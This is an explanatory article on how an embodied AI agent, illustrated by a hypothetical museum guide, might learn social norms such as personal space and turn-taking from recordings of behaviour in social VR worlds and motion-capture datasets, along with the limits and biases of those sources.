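# Learning Social Norms for Embodied Agents from Behaviour in Virtual Worlds

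## What an agent would have to learn, and why virtual worlds might teach it

An embodied agent is an AI system that acts through a body, which may be a robot or an avatar, the figure that represents a user in a virtual world. The agent shares space with people, who care about how close it stands, when it starts talking and where it points, as well as whether it finishes its task. People seldom write these expectations down, so programmers have few written rules to work from. An alternative is to train the agent on recordings of people interacting, and virtual worlds are one possible source.

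Social VR means multi-user virtual worlds that people enter with a headset, so that their body movements drive an avatar. One example is Somnium Space, which *Adults-Only Virtual World Somnium Space Is Returning To Steam* (Tocchio, 2026) describes as a free platform where adults meet, explore a persistent world and build things to share. Rec Room drew more than 150 million players and creators in ten years, and still had several million users a month when its owners announced in March 2026 that it would close, according to *元宇宙之死* ("The Death of the Metaverse"; 无梦生, 2026). Many of those people never wore a headset, since Rec Room also ran on phones, consoles and computers. Meta's Horizon Worlds has also shifted toward phones. *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* (Luna, 2026) reports that Meta decided in March to make it mobile-only, then days later kept headset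 access for the older worlds. Phone users steer with their thumbs, so recordings of them contain almost no body language.

A behaviour log is a time-stamped record of users' positions, movements, speech and actions in a virtual world. One line might give the position and direction of a user's head at a particular tenth of a second. Another might show that the user's microphone was on, and a third that the user muted someone.

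The running example is a hypothetical museum guide, which starts as an avatar in a virtual gallery and later becomes a robot in a real one. Two visitors are talking in front of an exhibit. The guide has to approach them, wait for a moment to speak, and point at the exhibit. If it interrupts them and recites the right facts, it has completed its task, but the visitors will still want it to leave.

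### Telling a norm from a habit, a rule and a wall

Suppose that, in a log from the virtual gallery, avatars repeatedly stop about 1.2 metres apart. Several quite different facts could explain this.

The behaviour may be a regularity, something people usually do whether or not anyone thinks they should. Perhaps the exhibit just looks best from 1.2 metres away.

The distance between two avatars may be a limit set by software rather than a choice made by the people in the room. Sharma (2022), in *Introducing a Personal Boundary for Horizon Worlds and Venues*, announced a feature that, when on, stops an avatar's forward movement almost 4 feet (about 1.2 metres) from another avatar.

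A platform rule is another candidate. The company that runs the world writes it and can punish users who break it. The *Community Standards* of Sansar, another virtual world, include a section on respecting other users' personal space.

Keeping this distance may instead be a social norm, a pattern of behaviour that people in a group expect of each other and disapprove of breaking. Someone who came closer would then risk a sanction, a reaction that marks the breach. In a virtual room, this can be stepping back from the person, muting or blocking them, or reporting them to the moderators.

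These can turn into one another. Meta left its boundary on by default because, Sharma wrote, "this will help to set behavioral norms". That is, the company hoped people would come to expect from each other the distance that the software first imposed. The announcement included no measurements, and checking whether this happened would take some care. Users can now switch the boundary off, but when two people meet, the stricter of their settings applies, so only pairs who have both switched it off show what distance people keep without it. Meta's *Understand the personal boundary setting in worlds* notes that phone users can come close to other phone users, while headset users keep their buffer. A log that omits device and settings would mix these cases together.

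Psychologists have their own terms for habit and norm. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) calls what most people do a descriptive norm, which is just a regularity, and what most people approve or disapprove of an injunctive norm. People confuse the two because they often coincide, but the researchers separated them in an experiment. They put a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car in a hospital car park and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. Visitors dropped the handbill 11% of the time when the floor was clean and 41% of the time when the researchers had strewn litter on it. When a stranger had just dropped a handbill in front of them, drawing their eyes to the floor, the figures were 6% and 54%.

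The visitors presumably disapproved of littering just as much on the dirty days, but an agent trained to copy what people did on those days would drop its handbill about two times in five. The broad effect seems solid, since FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again influenced littering. However, the replication found that even a single piece of litter can lead people to break the rule, whereas Cialdini and colleagues had seen slightly less littering with one piece on the ground than with none.

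The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a stricter definition, in terms of what people believe and prefer. In the account of Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, a rule R is a social norm in a population P, for situations of type S, if a large enough part of P

- knows that R exists and applies to S, and
- prefers to follow R in S on condition that enough others follow it (empirical expectations) and that enough others expect them to follow it, perhaps with sanctions in reserve (normative expectations).

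A norm depends partly on what people would do if their beliefs changed, which a log of their behaviour does not record. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not anyone else does, so brushing is a habit, however common it is. If the gallery's visitors would stand closer once they learned that nobody minded, their distance is a norm.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, apply much the same idea to robots. They define a norm as an instruction to do, or not do, something in a given context, which enough people in the community follow and demand that each other follow. Queueing for coffee is a norm by this definition, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference because nobody demands it.

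They also propose a way to store a norm in a machine. A number from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (prescribed), with 0.5 for optional, represents the strength of the demand, and a confidence interval around it represents how widely people follow the norm. For the guide, "interrupt two people who are talking" might be 0.1 in an ordinary gallery and close to 1 during a fire alarm. Norms also varied by context in their data. When they asked people to name the norms for everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms named belonged to only one scene. This is discouraging for attempts to train an agent for one setting on behaviour recorded in another, such as a museum guide on recordings from a virtual nightclub.

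Bicchieri agrees with Malle and colleagues that a norm can exist without anyone enforcing it. A room whose log shows no mutes or blocks may therefore still have many norms that everyone follows.

### What a log leaves out

Two logs from a virtual gallery with no personal boundary in force might each show one visitor walking up to another, at the same speed and from the same angle, stopping 40 cm away and saying hello. In one log, the second visitor turns, says hello back and talks for ten minutes. In the other, the second visitor blocks the newcomer within two seconds. Because the logs are identical until the reaction, an agent that learns only to reproduce the approach would treat both as equally good examples of stopping 40 cm away.

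The difference lies in what happened next, in the two people's existing relationship, or in a label that somebody adds afterwards. Each of these is harder to read than it sounds. On VRChat, a large social VR platform, a block removes each person from the other's view while both stay in the same room. The blocked person cannot tell, unless they hold moderation powers there, according to the community-run VRChat Wiki's *안전 모드 및 신뢰도 등급* ("Safety mode and trust ranks"). The pair might therefore go on standing 40 cm apart after the block, neither aware of the other, and look like friends in a log of positions alone. The log would have to include the block command to separate the cases.

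Even then, the block does not come with a reason. The second visitor may have disliked the distance, the voice or the avatar, or remembered a quarrel from last week. The welcome is ambiguous too, because old friends stand closer than a guide should. Silence means little, since many users do not report harmful behaviour, as VRChat acknowledges in *Our Commitment to Enhance User Trust and Safety*. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that people mostly punish breaches with signals such as silence, avoidance and withdrawal, which do not identify the rule that someone broke.

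Malle and colleagues sort the evidence from which people learn norms into four types. A log of the gallery could contain all four, though each type would have different gaps.

| Evidence | In the gallery log | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A visitor says "let them finish" | People rarely state norms aloud |
| Patterns of behaviour | Most newcomers wait before speaking | Obeying a prohibition usually leaves nothing to see |
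| Consequences | A visitor with a question waits, at some cost in time | The log omits what the visitor wanted |
| Approval and disapproval | Someone steps back, mutes or blocks | Praise for ordinary good conduct is rare |

Prohibitions are the hardest norms to learn from behaviour. If no visitor ever touches a stranger's face, an agent learning from the log cannot tell whether touching is taboo or visitors just had no interest in it. Malle and colleagues conclude that observation alone will not teach an agent to follow norms competently. They recommend building in some norms from the start and letting the agent learn the rest from instruction, observation and feedback.

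A later method by one of the same researchers shows how much a designer must assume to do without built-in norms. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little describe a learner that watches demonstrators carry out a task. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a given state, the learner treats that action as obligatory there. If they differ, it treats each of the actions they took as permitted. It treats anything nobody did as forbidden. In a simulated supermarket, the learner picked up the shopping task quickly and committed no violations. But the method needs demonstrators who all follow the same norms, and Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action it marks as obligatory may merely be the most efficient one. In a public virtual gallery, the learner would treat shouldering into a conversation as permissible if it saw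 even one visitor do it.

### How well current AI agents pick up norms

Modern AI models already have a great deal of social knowledge from their training text, so whether they also need recordings depends partly on how well they apply it. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 550 simulated scenes where an agent could reach an ordinary goal either politely or rudely, and the instructions did not mention the norm. Two of the eleven task types, avoiding interruption and approaching people before talking to them, are similar to the museum guide's job. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but respected the norm in only 24.7%.

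They did better once the researchers stated the rule. In a further comparison with Gemini 3 Pro, a neutral description of the relevant people and objects helped more than a list of general norms from a database. The models thus seem to have more trouble noticing that a norm applies than knowing that it exists. Such a guide would know that interrupting is rude but fail to register that these two people are having a conversation. Recordings might help, since they contain many moments when somebody noticed that a norm applied.

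Results on learning unfamiliar norms are less encouraging. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed a newcomer in simulated cafés and shops, each with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by. Breaking the norm was always physically possible, but anyone who did so was marked with a red cross that everyone could see. After 200 steps there, the newcomer had to finish new errands without a violation. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did so 55.3% of the time, though it completed 95.7% of the errands' goals. The best human attempts reached 88%. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm.

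The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other people's, and hardly at all from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a wrong belief despite 173 unpunished moves by others that contradicted it. Behaviour logs consist almost entirely of other people complying, the evidence these models used worst. The human participants mostly reported learning by watching others, or by watching combined with their own mistakes. Training did not close this gap. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on tasks of this type, its success on new norms rose from 0% to at most 13.7%, and its learning from others barely improved. A much larger model might respond better, and nobody in the study trained one on real human movement.

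Wynn and colleagues found the opposite fault: their newcomer copied too much. It joined a group of AI agents that shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden style rule, such as including a certain symbol. When the group also had meaningless quirks, the newcomer copied them along with the rule, and kept doing so even when penalised for it. A gallery guide with this fault would wait for a pause in the conversation but also bob up and down, because the regulars happen to do both.

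### Why use virtual worlds at all

In 2019, Malle and colleagues were lukewarm about using virtual worlds to teach robots norms. They reasoned that nobody wants a robot to learn by trial and error on real people, and that a game-like world would be safer but might be as hard to create as building the norms in from the start. Social VR reduces that difficulty somewhat, because people have already built and populated its worlds. But the people behind the avatars are real, so trial and error there raises the same concern. Learning from recordings avoids this problem because the agent doesn't try anything out on anyone.

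Virtual worlds are attractive partly for their scale. Cialdini and colleagues needed hidden observers and five days to watch 139 people deal with a handbill, while Rec Room had several million users a month. Measurements can also be more precise. The software must track every avatar's position in order to draw it, so the distance between two visitors can be calculated rather than estimated from camera footage, as it would be in a real gallery. This is true for everyone in the room at once, which matters because the guide's problem involves at least three parties. Some sanctions are also easier to detect than a frown on video. A mute, for example, is a command with a time, a sender and a target.

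However, avatars can have odd bodies. VRChat players can make their own, and VRChat's *Safety Resources* explains that the company has separate guidelines for this. It is hard to say whether 40 cm is close when one avatar is a three-metre dragon and the other is a talking mug. Touch is missing too. Sharma mentions that a user who runs into Meta's boundary feels nothing, and the same is true of most collisions between avatars. Users therefore have less reason to keep their distance from strangers, because they are unlikely to feel a bump.

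An anonymous user risks little by crowding someone, and the person crowded risks little by blocking them, whereas two museum visitors have to go on sharing the room. Play also makes behaviour harder to interpret. Sansar's rules forbid repeatedly shooting or pushing another user's avatar, but in a game room a shove may be part of the game, and an agent cannot tell a game from an assault by the avatars' coordinates.

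These objections apply more strongly to some things the guide must learn than to others. How far it should stand from visitors depends on bodies and touch, so distances measured in a virtual gallery probably need correcting before a robot uses them. Waiting for a pause depends mainly on voices, which belong to real people in both virtual and physical galleries, so it seems more likely to carry over. Both judgements are inferences from how the worlds work, and only a test with visitors could settle them.

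Building the guide then involves these steps:

1. Choose recordings that contain the situations the guide will meet.
2. Work out whose norms those recordings hold.
3. Obtain consent and the right to use them.
4. Train the guide on them.
5. Check what it has learned about personal space, turn-taking and gesture.
6. Keep harassment out of what it learns.
7. Test it where it will work, first in the virtual gallery and then in the real one.

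## Choosing the recordings

A good recording for the museum guide would show two people talking and a third approaching them, with enough of their bodies and voices to tell who was paying attention to whom. It would also run long enough to show how the pair reacted.

Scenes like this might appear in platforms' logs of ordinary use, recordings that users volunteer, researchers' VR studies, or motion capture of people in the same physical room. These sources differ in size by a factor of millions, but the largest are not the most useful for this guide.

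### Recordings that users volunteered

*Berkeley Open Extended Reality Recordings 2023 (BOXRR-23)*, assembled by Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), is a public collection of 4,717,215 VR movement recordings from 105,852 users in more than 50 countries. The largest earlier collection they found from a VR laboratory had 511 participants. The BOXRR-23 users were at home with their own headsets and no researcher was watching, so their movements are natural in that sense.

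Almost all of the recordings come from Beat Saber, a game in which players slice oncoming blocks in time to music, with a sabre in each hand. Players attach a recording when they submit a score to an online leaderboard, so that others can check that the score is genuine. The other 55,178 recordings, just over 1%, come from Tilt Brush, a painting program whose users shared recordings so that others could watch a painting take shape. Nair and colleagues downloaded the files from public websites in April 2023. The recordings had been shared for other users rather than for researchers, which matters for consent.

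Each recording tracks one person. A Beat Saber file contains the position and orientation of the player's head and hands, recorded at least 60 times a second, and a list of game events, such as the angle at which a sabre hit each block. A Tilt Brush file tracks only the brush. Beat Saber players have to keep their heads clear of virtual walls, which is somewhat like respecting personal space, except that hitting a wall doesn't bother another person. An agent trained on the whole collection would see millions of examples of people dodging and swinging but none of anyone making room for another person, and even ten times as many recordings of the same kind wouldn't provide any.

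The collection could still help with the narrower problem of making a guide's arm move like a person's, which would probably make the guide easier for visitors to follow. Nair and colleagues suggest using the collection to train models that generate natural human movement. But Beat Saber rewards fast, forceful strokes, which are a bad model for pointing at an exhibit past somebody's head.

### What Roblox has, and what it has shown

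Platform logs do contain groups of people. Roblox, where users build games and play them together, is the most striking example because of its size. More than 150 million people use it every day, according to No Priors' *Introducing 4D Creation Open Beta* (2026), a February podcast interview with Roblox's chief executive, Dave Baszucki, who put their activity at about 13 billion hours a month.

Baszucki said that Roblox ultimately aims to store the history of everything that happens there, as the positions of things in 3D space rather than as video. Software could then replay any scene from any camera angle. This would help with training because an engineer could put the camera where a user's avatar was, reconstruct roughly what the user saw at each moment, and pair it with what the user did next. Imitation learning, which trains an agent to act as the recorded people did, uses such pairs.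 Baszucki's example was a safety incident, which staff could replay from five angles with sound. An engineer might also learn why a user blocked or reported someone by replaying the minutes beforehand.

Baszucki then talked about non-player characters (NPCs), the figures in a virtual world that software controls. He said Roblox was starting to train them on a combination of all its data, in a "privacy compliant way", and that they were starting to find their way around and play games. He agreed that this meant training on the 13 billion hours a month, and said that Roblox would never share the data.

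The nearest goal Baszucki described is an NPC that can play any Roblox game fairly well. A harder one is a double of a particular user, who would have to opt in. The double would watch that user and learn to copy their gestures and how they look at things and talk. Later still, people might send their doubles to do things for them. Baszucki imagined his double playing with his son or daughter for 15 minutes while he worked. He also imagined a young creator asking for a Benjamin Franklin NPC, much like a museum guide, that players could question about American history. He wouldn't predict when NPCs like these would be good enough.

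World models, which generate a scene directly instead of simulating it with a physics engine, came up separately in the interview. Baszucki called them exciting and said that Roblox was watching the field, but the training on users' behaviour that he described was for NPCs. Roblox also has its own research on world models, which it mentions in *Accelerating Creation, Powered by Roblox's Cube Foundation Model*, alongside a tool that turns a text prompt into a working object such as a car that players can drive. Put together, the two accounts give this picture:

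| Project | Status in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Objects that work, made from a text prompt | In public beta; players had made over 160,000 in early access |
| "Real-time dreaming", based on world models | Early demonstration |
| NPCs trained on users' behaviour | Training under way, by Baszucki's account |
| A replayable history of everything on Roblox | Long-term aim |
| An opt-in double of a user | Idea, with no release date |
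| Doubles that act on a user's behalf | Idea |

The projects most relevant to social norms have therefore produced the fewest results. The NPC project also has a different goal, which is to play well. An NPC could become good at a game by copying strong players, and in a game where everyone races for the same coins, strong players push past the others. The NPC could play well without noticing that two players are in the middle of a conversation. The logs may well contain thousands of polite approaches to people who are talking, but somebody would have to find them and train on them deliberately.

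### Scenes that researchers set up

Staged VR studies are far smaller. Nair and colleagues list nine collections from VR laboratories, with between one and 511 participants each. Judging by their titles, several were attempts to identify people from their movements.

A staged study gives researchers control over the scene. LocoVR, for instance, had pairs of people walk around each other in virtual homes. A study for the museum guide could put three people in a virtual gallery and have one of them repeatedly approach the other two. It could also hire an actor to approach badly, by standing too close or interrupting. Ordinary logs may contain few clear breaches, but an actor can commit them on demand, much as Cialdini and colleagues had a stranger drop a handbill at the right moment. Afterwards the researchers can ask the pair what bothered them.

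The drawback is that participants know they are in a study. Someone who would block a pushy stranger in a public world may put up with a pushy actor for twenty minutes because they assume it's part of the experiment. The questions afterwards would reveal some of this, but the recorded reactions would probably still be too mild.

Motion capture in a physical room has the same weakness, but it records far more detail. The best match for the guide is Embody 3D, from Meta's Codec Avatars Lab. It contains 500 person-hours of movement from 439 participants, recorded by 80 cameras around a room (McLean, Meendering and colleagues, 2025). Person-hours count each person separately, so an hour of conversation between two people adds two hours to the total.

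About 280 of the person-hours show people interacting:

- 59.4 are conversations between two people, which is just under 30 hours by the clock.
- 125.2 are conversations in larger groups, some of them with chairs, a couch or a high table.
- 49.2 are shared activities, such as playing games or assembling furniture.
- 46.4 are scenes of three or four people in a small mock apartment, living together or hosting guests. This comes to between 12 and 15 hours by the clock.

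The other 221 person-hours show individuals jumping, walking, moving their hands and so on. The researchers often recorded several of these people at once to save time, so the distances between them mostly reflect how the staff spread them out.

Embody 3D records the motion of whole bodies, including fingers, and has a separate audio track for each speaker, so researchers can work out who was talking, who was listening and how everyone stood at the time. Video collections can be much larger. Seamless Interaction, for example, has 8,130 person-hours of conversation. But McLean and colleagues point out that footage from a single camera doesn't place several people in a common 3D space, so it is a poor source for measuring the distance between them.

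For the guide, the main problem with Embody 3D is that the room is small. The cameras cover 3.6 by 3.6 metres. If two people stand talking in the middle, a newcomer starting from the furthest corner has only about 2.5 metres to walk. In a gallery, visitors may notice the guide from much further off, and how it moves over the first ten metres could matter as much as where it stops. The conversations are also partly acted. Research assistants gave instructions throughout, and participants had to talk angrily, happily or sadly on request, although some conversations were unguided.

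### Larger collections from the physical world

Two collections from 2026 are bigger than Embody 3D. HiPHI, which Noitom Robotics released in August, contains 617.5 hours of precise motion capture from 132 actors, according to 凤凰网科技's *诺亦腾机器人开源HiPHI数据集* (2026) ("Noitom Robotics open-sources the HiPHI dataset"). Whole-body movement makes up 371.8 hours, and the other 245.7 show people handling objects. Models trained on HiPHI have enabled a humanoid robot to run, crawl, carry boxes and pull a suitcase. These skills could help a robot guide get around the building, but none of them involves talking to people.

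NVIDIA's Human-1M is larger still. It consists of first-person video that people recorded as they did things, with head and hand tracking and text descriptions. According to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026), a blog post from November, the collection contains a million hours, of which NVIDIA has made 100,000 public. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), on NVIDIA's own blog, confirms the 100,000 public hours and links to a tool for exploring Human-1M.

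O’Shei writes that NVIDIA is keeping the other 900,000 hours to itself, but 于雷 (2026), in *英伟达扩展机器人平台* ("NVIDIA expands its robotics platform"), reports that partners in NVIDIA's Cosmos Coalition can use the full collection. NVIDIA announced Human-1M at a conference in Berlin on 21 October, the date of 于雷's report and a month before O’Shei's post.

Human-1M provides good evidence that robots can learn from recordings of people. NVIDIA used the open hours, along with other human and robot data, to train a model called GR00T 2. Docca reports that the model succeeded 71% of the time on average with one demonstration of each of 50 tasks, and 95% with five. But NVIDIA presents it as a way to teach robots manual skills, and the early users are trying it on laundry and server assembly. A first-person camera also misses most of its wearer's body and shows other people's reactions only when they are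 in front of it.

The table compares the sources for the guide's purposes. The last two columns are judgements based on how people made the recordings.

| Source | Scale | People per scene | Signals | Naturalness | Visible sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform logs (Roblox) | About 13 billion hours a month | One to a crowd | Position, actions, speech; body movement only with suitable equipment | High, though often within a game | Blocks, mutes and reports, if logged; the reasons are missing |
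| Volunteered recordings (BOXRR-23) | 4,717,215 recordings, 105,852 users | One | Head and hands, or a brush | High, but only for solo play | None |
| Staged VR studies | 1 to 511 participants in the nine that Nair and colleagues list | As many as the researchers choose | Head and hands; speech if the researchers add it | Medium | Stepping back or objecting; researchers can ask why |
| In-person capture in a studio (Embody 3D) | 500 person-hours, 439 participants | One to four, or more | Whole body, fingers, separate voices | Low to medium, since staff give instructions | Posture and tone of voice, but few breaches to react to |
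| In-person capture with worn cameras (Human-1M) | 100,000 open hours | Varies with the activity | First-person video, head and hands | Medium | Only when the other person is in view |

Together, Roblox users spend 500 hours on the platform about every tenth of a second. A log of that tenth of a second would contain as many hours as Embody 3D, but no complete conversation and, for most users, no real body movement.

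### What the equipment records

Suppose one of the two visitors notices the guide coming. She glances at it, keeps her body turned toward her friend, and half raises a hand to mean "one moment". A polite guide would stop where it is. Whether an agent could learn this from a recording depends on her equipment.

If she is using a keyboard, a phone or a game controller, almost all of it is lost. The log has her avatar's position, the direction it faces, her speech, and any ready-made gesture she triggers with a button. It may also have the direction of her camera, which is a rough clue to what she is looking at. On many platforms the camera turns independently of the avatar, so she could watch the guide approach while her avatar faces a wall. The software also generates her avatar's walk, typically moving every avatar at the same speed and swinging its arms. When an avatar stands quietly beside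 two people talking, its user may be listening or may have stepped away.

This limits what Roblox could do with its logs, since many people play it on phones and computers. The double that Baszucki described would copy a user's gestures, but a phone user provides hardly any. The double could still learn when the user tends to speak, how close their avatar stands to others and which ready-made gestures they like.

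An ordinary VR headset with two hand controllers provides three-point tracking, which records the position and orientation of the head and both hands. It would record the visitor's raised hand, and her glance if she turned her head. It would miss a glance made only with the eyes, unless the headset also tracks those. It doesn't directly track her torso, hips or feet, so it can't show that she kept her body turned toward her friend.

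Software can estimate the movement of the rest of the body from a few tracked points. Nair and colleagues cite work that does this and suggest applying it to BOXRR-23. The results can look convincing, but a head and two hands are compatible with many positions of the feet, and the software has to select one. This hardly matters for an animated film, but a guide that has to learn whether someone's stance invites it to join a conversation would be learning partly from another model's estimates.

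Full-body tracking, whether with cameras as in Embody 3D or with extra sensors on the waist and feet, would record the visitor's stance as well as her hand. With finger tracking, it would also distinguish a raised palm from a wave. It still wouldn't necessarily show where she was looking. Embody 3D has cameras pointed at participants' faces, but McLean and colleagues do not list gaze among the signals they provide, so users of the data would have to infer it from the direction of the head.

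### A source for the guide

The best main source for the museum guide would be a new staged study in the virtual gallery, with Embody 3D as a supplement. Each session would have three participants, each with a headset, a separate microphone, and sensors on their waist and feet. Two would look around together and talk about whatever they liked. The third would have to get their attention to tell them something about an exhibit. The participants would take turns in this third role, and occasionally an actor would fill it and behave badly.

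Such a study could be fairly small. With an approach every two minutes, a hundred 20-minute sessions would yield a thousand approaches. The recordings would total 100 person-hours, a fifth as much as Embody 3D, and all of them would be relevant to the guide's task. After each session, participants would say which approaches had bothered them and why, providing the labels that platform logs lack.

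The GR00T 2 results give some reason to think that a thousand examples can be enough, though that is very few next to the billions of hours at Roblox. That model needed only a few demonstrations of each task once it had trained on a large and general collection. Embody 3D could serve as the general collection here, because it shows how people stand, turn and gesture while they talk. However, the guide might need many more examples than a robot arm does, because joining a conversation lacks the clear end state of a task like folding laundry. Training the guide on the first hundred approaches, then two hundred and so on, would show whether adding more still improved it.

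The other sources have more basic problems. Baszucki said Roblox won't share its data, so a museum couldn't train on it. The scenes in BOXRR-23 have nobody to approach. Human-1M might become useful once the guide is a robot and has to hand someone a leaflet. Embody 3D would not be enough on its own, because its stage is too small to capture most of the approach and its participants had little reason to rebuff anyone.

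The biggest worry about a staged study is that people may be more tolerant in it than on a day out. Once the virtual gallery opens, the museum could check this by recording, with permission, how ordinary visitors approach each other. If visitors keep further away than the participants did, or wait longer before speaking, the guide should learn from the visitors instead. The recordings would need to include each visitor's device and settings.

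## Whose norms the recordings contain

The people in a virtual gallery are unlikely to match the people in the real one. On a Saturday, a museum has retired couples, families with pushchairs, and tourists who share no language with the staff. Someone in a social VR world has usually bought a headset and may have spent hundreds of evenings there. A guide trained on recordings of these regulars would learn how they treat each other and treat all other visitors the same way.

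A staged study doesn't avoid this. If the museum recruits participants by advertising on VRChat, it will get VRChat users, who will bring the customs they learned there.

### Who is on the platforms in late 2026

Figures on who uses these platforms are scarce. Road to VR's *‘VRChat’ Reveals Key Stats, Claiming Significant Growth in Japanese Usership* reports some figures that VRChat released in spring 2026. On average, 100,000 people were online at once. The record was 158,192, during a Japanese-language concert in February. VRChat also announced 3.9-times growth in Japan, but didn't explain what it had measured or over what period. An outside estimate puts Japan's share of VRChat's mobile downloads at 25%.

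Virtual Girl Nem, a Japanese author who performs online as an animated character, and the anthropologist Liudmila Bredikhina have surveyed social VR users several times. Their first Social VR Lifestyle Survey, in 2021, received 1,197 responses, according to grape Japan. VIVERSE's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2024 Metaverse Identity Survey* reports 1,012 responses to the 2024 survey, 73.3% of them from Japan. The 2025 survey had 901 respondents, 82% of whom mainly used VRChat, according to the VR site VRDB.

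Japan's share of the 2024 answers is thus about three times its share of VRChat's mobile downloads. Download counts differ from user counts, and people on phones may differ from people in headsets, but much of the gap is probably because a Japanese performer helps to run the survey, which affects who hears about it. A museum that asked for volunteered recordings would likewise hear mostly from the friends and followers of whoever did the asking.

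Other platforms have changed so much this year that their names are a poor guide to who uses them. Rec Room closed on 1 June. McFerran (2026), in *Rec Room*, reports that an unofficial revival, *Rec Room: A New Semester*, appeared on the games store Steam on 24 November. The revival uses the original's name and artwork, and McFerran expects a copyright complaint. Meta seems to be preparing a separate app for Horizon Worlds and its phone games, according to Luna (2026), in *Meta Is Working To Spin Off Worlds From The Horizon Mobile App*. Sutrich (2026), in *I played with Meta's new AI gaming engine reboot*, compares Meta's approach to an Instagram feed of games. A Horizon log from 2022, when people entered with headsets, would contain different users from one recorded this autumn.

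Second Life, which opened in 2003, is a virtual world designed for ordinary screens. Schultz points out in *Nonverbal Communication in Social VR* that most people there communicate by text or voice.

The last column of this table is a judgement from how people use each platform.

| Platform | Form in late 2026 | Who would dominate its recordings |
|---|---|---|
| VRChat | Open on headsets, computers and phones | Regulars, many of them Japanese |
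| Roblox | Open, mainly on phones and computers; over 150 million users a day | Children and teenagers playing games |
| Horizon Worlds | Mainly phone games; headsets still work in the older worlds | Phone players in new recordings, headset users in old ones |
| Rec Room | Closed; unofficial revivals only | Its most devoted former players |
| Second Life | A world for ordinary screens | People who type or talk, with little body language |

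Any of these imbalances could change what a guide learns. Children chase and crowd each other more than adults do, so a guide trained mainly on children might learn that people welcome being run at. Language differences can make a polite approach look unwelcome. If a newcomer greets two people in English and they carry on talking in Japanese, they may be snubbing the newcomer, or they may not have understood the greeting.

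Norms also depend on what a world is for. Chen, Bellucci and Jacucci (2026) note in *Understanding Newcomer Persistence in Social VR* that erratic movements which are fine in a game can seem aggressive in a social world. The way people steer can change how close they stop. Equipment affects who is recorded as well as which signals are captured. In YouGov's *Metaverse in 2025*, a poll of American adults, 40% of headset owners said they would take part more if equipment cost less. Sensors for the waist and feet cost extra, so the recordings that capture body language best come from people who were willing to spend the most on equipment.

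### Country and distance

People bring some habits of their home country into virtual worlds. *Sociocultural conventions in avatar-mediated nonverbal communication* (Hasler and Friedman, 2012) compared how far apart pairs of avatars stood. Asian pairs stood farther apart than European pairs, according to an advance summary in *Intercultural Collaborative Learning in Virtual Worlds* (Hasler, 2011).

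Most participants used the same cartoon avatar, and only their avatars' names hinted at their ethnicity. The difference therefore seems to come from the people rather than from how their avatars looked. The control was imperfect because the participants who customised their avatars were mostly European.

Hasler's description of the avatars matches UNIworld, a virtual world built for a 2009 lecture series that connected 18 universities, so the pairs were probably students. Hasler also gave a questionnaire to 86 students from the series. Of the 43 Asian students who answered it, 40 were Chinese, and of the 32 Europeans, 17 were Swiss. If the pairs came from the same pool, "Asian and European" mostly meant Chinese and Swiss. Hasler's summary gives the direction of the difference but not its size, so a designer couldn't use it to decide how much distance to add for visitors in Shanghai.

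Two other studies had similar results. In the laboratory, Sicorello, Stevanov and colleagues (2019) found that Japanese participants preferred larger distances than Germans, and that differences in how people react to eye contact could not explain this. *Virtual proxemics “in the wild”* (2026) reports a study at public fairs in which 184 Japanese and Italian adults wore headsets and set their preferred distance from virtual people. The Japanese participants again chose larger distances.

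Participants in the study at the fairs also took a timed test meant to detect bias they might not admit to. Those with a stronger bias in favour of Caucasians kept Asian figures further away than Caucasian ones. A guide that copied these distances would stand further from some visitors because of their ethnicity. It should not learn this as a norm, but the pattern is a regularity in the data, and a larger sample of the same people would only give a more precise estimate of it.

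### What regulars have got used to

Time on a platform changes what people think looks natural. In *Experience Level Influences User's Criteria for Avatar Animation Realism*, Huang, Singh and Miller (2025) showed 37 people 64 short animations of an avatar doing things such as standing, walking and talking. Participants rated each animation from 1 to 10 for how much it felt like watching a real human user.

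Some of the animations came from professional motion capture. For others, a researcher performed the same actions in VRChat with three-point tracking, where software estimates the leg movements. The table shows how the VRChat recordings were rated relative to the motion capture.

| Time spent in VRChat | Participants | VRChat recordings compared with motion capture |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 hours | 18 | 2.96 points lower |
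| 10 to 500 hours | 12 | 0.85 points higher |
| Over 500 hours | 7 | 0.82 points lower (not statistically significant) |

The first result is large. Most museum visitors belong to that group, so a guide that moved like a VRChat avatar would probably look wrong to them. This is another reason to take the guide's body movements from motion capture data such as Embody 3D.

The effect of more experience is less clear. The middle group preferred the VRChat recordings, but the most experienced group did not, and that group of seven was too small to show whether their preference had really shifted back. Everyone also saw the animations in the same order because of a coding error, although Huang and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis. When they added jitter, lag and other typical VRChat faults to the motion capture, experienced users did not rate it significantly higher.

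The participants' comments suggest that newcomers to VRChat and regulars applied different tests. Newcomers asked whether a human body could move that way, and one said of a tilted figure that "only Michael Jackson could move like that". Regulars asked whether they or their friends had ever managed the movement in VRChat.

Experience also affects who appears in recordings. Chen and colleagues interviewed 24 VRChat users, 13 newcomers and 11 with more experience. One had spent at least a hundred hours on the platform before speaking to anyone. Others described veterans who already had friends, stayed in private rooms and had little interest in newcomers. If this is typical, recordings from public rooms contain many hesitant newcomers and too few established friendships. Two old friends chatting in front of a painting would be more like the people in private rooms, which are also the hardest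 rooms to record with everyone's agreement.

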